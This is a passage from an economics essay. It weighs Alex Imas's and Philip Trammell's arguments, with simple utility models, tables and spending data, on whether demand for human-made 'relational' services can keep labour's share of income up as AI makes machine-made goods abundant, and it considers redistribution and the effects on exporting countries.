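Spending by income group also fits Imas's argument, though the amounts are small. In 2024, the highest-income fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the lowest fifth (Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), 2025). They spent only 3.1 times as much on food, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Food spending as a share of income declines as income rises*. Imas reports that the ratios for restaurant meals, entertainment and education are well above the ratio for total spending. The top fifth spent $4,492 on education, according to FRED's *Expenditures* (2025), nearly three times as much as the average household.

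But $4,492 is only 3% of what the top fifth spent. For the average household, education, entertainment and personal care together make up less than 8% of spending, while housing takes a third. These budgets understate the size of the relational sector because governments and insurers pay for most schooling and medical care. Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans working in it, close to a third of all workers.

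The weakest step is the fourth, that relational goods in particular have a high income elasticity. The exclusivity experiments described earlier did not test whether people, as they get richer, care more about having what others lack.

### How a mild liking for human work could dominate spending

Philip Trammell expects labour's share to fall towards zero in the long run, but he begins with an example in which it rises to almost 100%. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, he imagines machines that can do anything a person can, so that only human-intrinsic goods, such as a concert by human performers, still need people. A consumer's well-being, or utility, is

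u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the amount of machine-made goods she has, L is the amount of human-intrinsic goods, and e is about 2.718. Machine-made goods can add up to 10 to her utility, while human ones can add at most 1. She could live very well without any human work.

Prices depend on what one more unit of each good would add to utility, which is 10e^−K for machine-made goods and e^−L for human ones. If prices were out of line with these values, buyers could gain by switching from one good to the other. Spending is price times quantity, so

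labour's share of spending = L·e^−L ÷ (L·e^−L + 10K·e^−K)

The number of people hardly grows, so L stays at 1, while machines can make more machines and K can grow without limit.

| Machine-made goods (K) | Value of one more unit | Spending on machine-made goods | Spending on human goods | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.0045 | 0.37 | 99% |

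When K doubles from 5 to 10, the value of one more unit falls by more than 99%. Twice as many machine-made goods therefore sell for a tiny fraction of what the smaller number did. Someone with a garage full of cars and a robot that cooks anything she likes gets almost nothing from another car, but she would still enjoy a concert.

At K = 10, machine-made goods provide about 94% of her utility and take 1% of her spending, so human work has not become more important to her well-being. Water is cheaper than diamonds for the same reason. People can't live without water, but one more glass is worth very little to someone with a tap.

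Trammell argues that standard growth models leave out this possibility because they combine all goods into a single "output". In such a model, labour keeps a high share of income only if making everything, including machines, requires people. In his example, machines can build more machines without human labour, which is scarce only as part of what consumers buy.

### Why labour's share might fall anyway

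Trammell doubts that this will happen, partly because other things besides human work will stay scarce. Natural beaches, historical artefacts, minerals and patented products may remain limited while ordinary machine-made goods become abundant. Suppose the consumer can also rent a beach house, that the supply of beach houses is as fixed as the supply of human-made goods, and that she values them five times as much. At K = 10, machine-made goods still take almost none of her spending, but labour's share falls from 99% to about 17%, and nearly all the rest goes to the owners of the beach houses. Imas accepts that land, energy and compute could absorb a lot of income, so on this point the two differ mainly about how much.

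Some machine work may also keep its value however much of it there is, because people use it to compete. If two companies in a lawsuit each have an AI legal team, and the bigger team tends to win, doubling both teams leaves each company just as keen to get ahead. Trammell's other examples are military equipment, cybersecurity and marketing. He also thinks more machines would always be useful to some people, such as philanthropists with good causes to fund or anyone who could buy extra years of life.

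#### Limited time

Human services take up the buyer's time as well as her money. Trammell adapts his formula to

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L

where L is now the fraction of her time that she spends on human-intrinsic goods, and N is the quality of the machine-made alternative. Once she has plenty of machine-made goods, an hour with them is worth about N and an hour with human ones is worth 1. If N is 0.5, she spends all her time on human goods. If N is 2, she would turn down a free concert ticket, because going would cost her something better.

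Trammell expects most rich people will eventually prefer driverless taxis, and says those who do would not take a taxi with a driver even for free. A handmade mug takes no more time to drink from than a factory-made one, but he points out that people also have limited appetites and storage space.

This argument assumes that machine-made experiences will be better in every way except that no human provides them. That seems plausible for taxi rides and perhaps for films. It is less convincing for a patient who wants a nurse's company, because being with another person is the experience she is seeking.

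#### New products

Trammell's most important objection is that people keep inventing new things to buy. The Coca-Cola Company can limit the supply of Coke to whatever amount earns it the most, which puts it in a stronger position than workers, who compete with one another. If its rivals had only made more 7Up, drinkers would have tired of 7Up and Coke would have taken a growing share of their spending. Instead, the rivals invented new drinks, and the original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today.

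He makes the same point about whole economies. In the year 1000, a Mongolian economist could have reasoned that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted, and would then spend nearly all their money on singers. A thousand years later, singers still receive almost none of what people spend. People have more than enough horses and cheese, but they also have cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

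To represent this, Trammell lets the most that machine-made goods can add to utility rise as people or machines invent new ones:

u = N(1 − e^−K/N) + (1 − e^−L)

N is now that maximum. With L still at 1, the result depends on whether N keeps up with K.

| Machine-made goods (K) | Labour's share with no new products (N = 1) | Labour's share if new products keep pace (N = K) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
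| 10 | 99.9% | 9% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 1% |

Between these extremes, if K reached 100 and N only 20, labour's share would be 35%. A moderate slowdown in invention would therefore make a large difference to workers.

New products have also often created human work. In *Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences*, Struck and Velic (2019) attribute labour's large share of income after centuries of automation to a shift in demand towards ever more sophisticated goods. Such a shift may not protect labour's share if AI can both invent and make those goods. People could also think of new human-intrinsic goods, such as new sports, but Trammell notes that these are limited to what humans can do, while machine-made goods are not. He accepts that demand for some human goods may last indefinitely. People already spend more on watching humans play chess than on watching computers, even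 though computers play better.

#### The race between preferences and technology

Hubmer's work gives Trammell some evidence from recent history. An earlier version of the paper, Hubmer (2018), estimates in percentage points how much different forces changed labour's share of American income.

| | 1950–1982 | 1982–2007 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms replace labour with cheaper machines | −3.6 | −8.0 | −11.6 |
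| Richer buyers choose labour-intensive products | +4.2 | +3.5 | +7.7 |
| Buyers switch to products that machines make cheaper | −0.1 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| Total change in the model | +0.4 | −5.5 | −5.0 |
| Actual change | +0.2 | −6.8 | −6.6 |

Until 1982, demand from richer buyers made up for what workers lost to machines. After that, equipment prices fell about twice as fast as before, and workers lost more to machines than they gained from buyers' preferences.

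These figures support Trammell's conclusion better than his reason for it. In Hubmer's model, the main loss comes from firms using fewer workers to make the same products, which can't happen to a good that includes human work by definition. An orchestra can't replace its violinists and still offer a concert by human performers. Trammell's argument instead requires audiences to leave the concert for a new product. He replies that each of Hubmer's 362 products is a changing collection, in which newer varieties that need less labour replace older ones. That is probably true of many products, but Hubmer's figures don't separate the two effects.

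#### Status through wealth

Trammell thinks rich people will increasingly compete for status by owning things rather than by buying human work, so their spending may not keep labour's share up. They already buy sports teams, newspapers and space companies, and some care about their place on lists of the richest people. Those who invest their money also grow richer than those who spend it on servants and banquets, so over time more of the world's wealth belongs to people with little interest in such spending. In principle, two people competing to own more machines could drive labour's share towards zero.

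### Do today's rich show what everyone will buy?

Imas suggests looking at billionaires, who can already buy nearly anything. They wear handmade clothes, collect art by particular artists and eat food prepared by hand.

In a comment on the essay, Trammell objected that the rich have spent more than the poor on human work since the Dark Ages, yet people today, who are hundreds of times richer than people were then, still spend almost nothing on human performers. Knowing how a medieval Englishman with 40 times the average income of his day spent his money is little help in predicting how an American on $40,000 a year spends hers.

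Imas replied that the medieval Englishman had no automated alternatives, whereas today's rich can choose from everything that factories and software produce and still pay for human work. He also said the focus on performers was misleading, because most of the relational sector is ordinary services such as care and teaching. He thinks that once AI takes over the paperwork and other routine parts of these jobs, customers will mainly pay for contact with a person.

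Trammell answered that today's rich can only choose among machine-made products that already exist. They may buy handmade clothes because nobody has yet invented what they would rather have. He agreed that the relational sector's share of spending may have risen over time if medicine and coffee shops count as partly relational.

Trammell and Imas both expect new products and think that labour's share could fall. They disagree on whether new machine-made products will reduce spending on human services as fast as rising wealth increases it. Trammell thinks they will, but Imas doesn't.

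History can't settle how much of the economy human-made goods could hold. Growth in spending on hospitals and schools doesn't show that patients and pupils will insist on people once machines can do the work, because no machine could do it while that spending grew. Trades that machines have already entered are more informative, but the evidence from them is mixed. The United States has far fewer musicians per head than it did in 1900, while ordering tablets have hardly reduced the number of waiters, though tablets can't do the part of the job that involves carrying food.

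Detailed records of what the rich buy don't show how much of the economy human-made goods could hold, either. In *The Innovation Engel Curve*, Carvalho, Jaimovich and Rebelo (2026) studied the transactions of 604,499 American households from 2015 to 2019. They classified a firm as a luxury firm if the top 1% of spenders provided more than half of its sales. The top 1% spent 30% of their money at such firms, and everyone else spent less than 1%. Part of this gap follows from the definition. A luxury firm also doesn't have to sell much human work, since it could rent out private jets. In the paper's model, "artisans" make exclusive goods using only labour, but this is an assumption.

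### Who would have the money

People need money to buy human services, and most people's money comes from wages. Imas's second step, that cheaper goods make people richer, holds for a worker only if her pay falls by less than prices do. In the earlier example, the household could spend more on human services because it still earned $60,000. If AI reduced its earnings to $15,000, it could still buy the same standard goods for $10,000 but would have only $5,000 left for human services, half of what it used to spend. Rent also might not fall along with other prices.

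The same thing happens in Trammell's first example. When K is 5, someone with less than 38% of the average budget buys no human goods, because cheap machine-made goods benefit her more.

Most of the demand might then have to come from the owners of AI and other capital. Suppose 100 workers live in an economy with a total income of $40 million, as in the earlier case of rich owners. Machines now do everything except human services, and workers keep the full price of the human services they provide. Workers spend 10% of their income on one another's services. The table shows how much each worker earns when owners spend different shares of their own income on human services. In the last column, the government taxes the owners and gives workers enough to bring their combined income, including wages, to half of the $40 million.

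| Share of income that owners spend on human services | Average wage without redistribution | Average wage with redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $8,700 | $24,000 |
| 10% | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 20% | $72,700 | $60,000 |

If owners spend 2%, workers earn far less than the $40,000 living wage. At 20%, they earn more than the $60,000 they made before AI. Imas's evidence that richer people buy more human work supports the bottom row, while Trammell's argument about status supports the top one. BLS figures show that the highest-income fifth spent 56 cents of every dollar they earned before tax in 2025, though taxes took some of the rest.

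Practical limits also count against the bottom row. If one person in a hundred received nearly all the income, each of them would have to employ the equivalent of 99 people to keep everyone in work. A rich family can use a cook, a gardener and several tutors, but it would struggle to keep 99 people busy. A wealthy middle class could buy far more haircuts and piano lessons because it has more people.

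Imas has described how an economy could shrink if owners had all the standard goods they wanted and displaced workers could afford nothing. He thinks the desire for status and exclusivity would counter this, because the owners would always want something more. Their spending could keep money circulating, but workers would depend on what a few people happen to want.

In Carvalho and colleagues' model, inequality has another drawback, which is slower economic growth. Rich people spend extra income on exclusive goods, which creates jobs for artisans but leaves inventors with fewer customers for new mass-market products. They estimate that this effect explains 40% of the slowdown in American growth per person, which fell from 2.13% a year in the 1980s to 1.65% in the 2010s.

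A broad rise in demand might not help everyone equally. *Income-Driven Labor Market Polarization* finds that the products people buy more of as they get richer tend to use a lot of both low-skill and high-skill work. In its model, this effect accounts for 64% of the rise in low-skill jobs' share of American employment between 1980 and 2016, and 28% of the rise in high-skill jobs' share. Richer customers may want more therapists and cleaners, but not more of the mid-level office workers whose jobs AI threatens.

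### Redistribution and wage subsidies

In his essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Ozimek expects a wealthier nation to buy more restaurant meals, personal training and handmade goods, provided politicians can agree to share the gains from AI. He considers sharing them a political problem, not an economic one, because the growth that makes incomes less equal also provides the money to redistribute. One reader replied that even America's current, modest redistribution meets vicious opposition.

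The last table shows that sharing the money raises wages only if the people who receive it spend more of it on human services than the owners would have. In the bottom row, average wages fall from $72,700 to $60,000. Workers are still much better off because their total income is $200,000 each, but most of that comes from the government.

Ozimek also believes that work itself is good for people, and he worries that generous payments could make them want to work less. He and his colleague Ben Glasner therefore propose a wage subsidy, in which the government adds to what an employer pays. Suppose a restaurant would pay a pianist at most $12 an hour and she won't work for less than $18. If the government adds $8 an hour, she receives $20 and can take the job.

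However, if plenty of other pianists would accept $18 an hour, the restaurant needs to pay only $10 of that and keeps part of the subsidy's benefit. The subsidy is also expensive, since paying $8 an hour for 10 million full-time workers would cost about $160 billion a year.

As Ozimek acknowledges, a wage subsidy can increase demand for human work only where some demand already exists. If diners liked a machine's music so much that they would not listen to a pianist even for free, as in Trammell's example of limited time, the restaurant would pay her nothing and the government would have to cover her whole wage. The subsidy is most useful where customers value human work but not quite enough to pay a living wage for it.

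### Countries that export standard goods

Imas says his argument works best for rich countries, and the outlook for countries that make standard goods for them is more complicated and possibly worrying. Most relational services must be provided near the customer. If Americans save money on shirts and spend it on restaurants and nurses, the new jobs will be in America.

Suppose a garment factory in a poor country pays $4 million a year in wages, and its workers spend a quarter of that on local barbers, cooks and tutors. If robots in rich countries start sewing the shirts, the workers lose their wages and the local services lose $1 million a year in business. Shirts may get cheaper, but the workers no longer have that income to spend.

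Some human work can earn money from other countries. Tourists visit, tutors teach by video, and customers abroad buy handwoven cloth. Nurses can emigrate and send money home, if rich countries let them in. But such work may pay very little, as it does for most of India's handloom weavers.

*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models a more hopeful case. Cheaper AI from abroad makes a developing country's formal businesses more productive, which raises household incomes. If people insist on buying local services along with other goods, workers move into informal jobs, which are outside the reach of tax and labour law, such as street trading or paid housework. Their real wages rise because there are too few of them to meet demand, but they don't gain contracts or pensions. The wage rise depends on formal businesses producing and earning more, which a factory that has lost its foreign customers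 can't do.

A government in this position would also find it harder to use Ozimek's remedies. The United States could tax AI companies' profits and subsidise the wages of pianists in Ohio, but Bangladesh could tax only the profits those companies earned there. Its garment workers also cannot vote on how Americans spend the rest.
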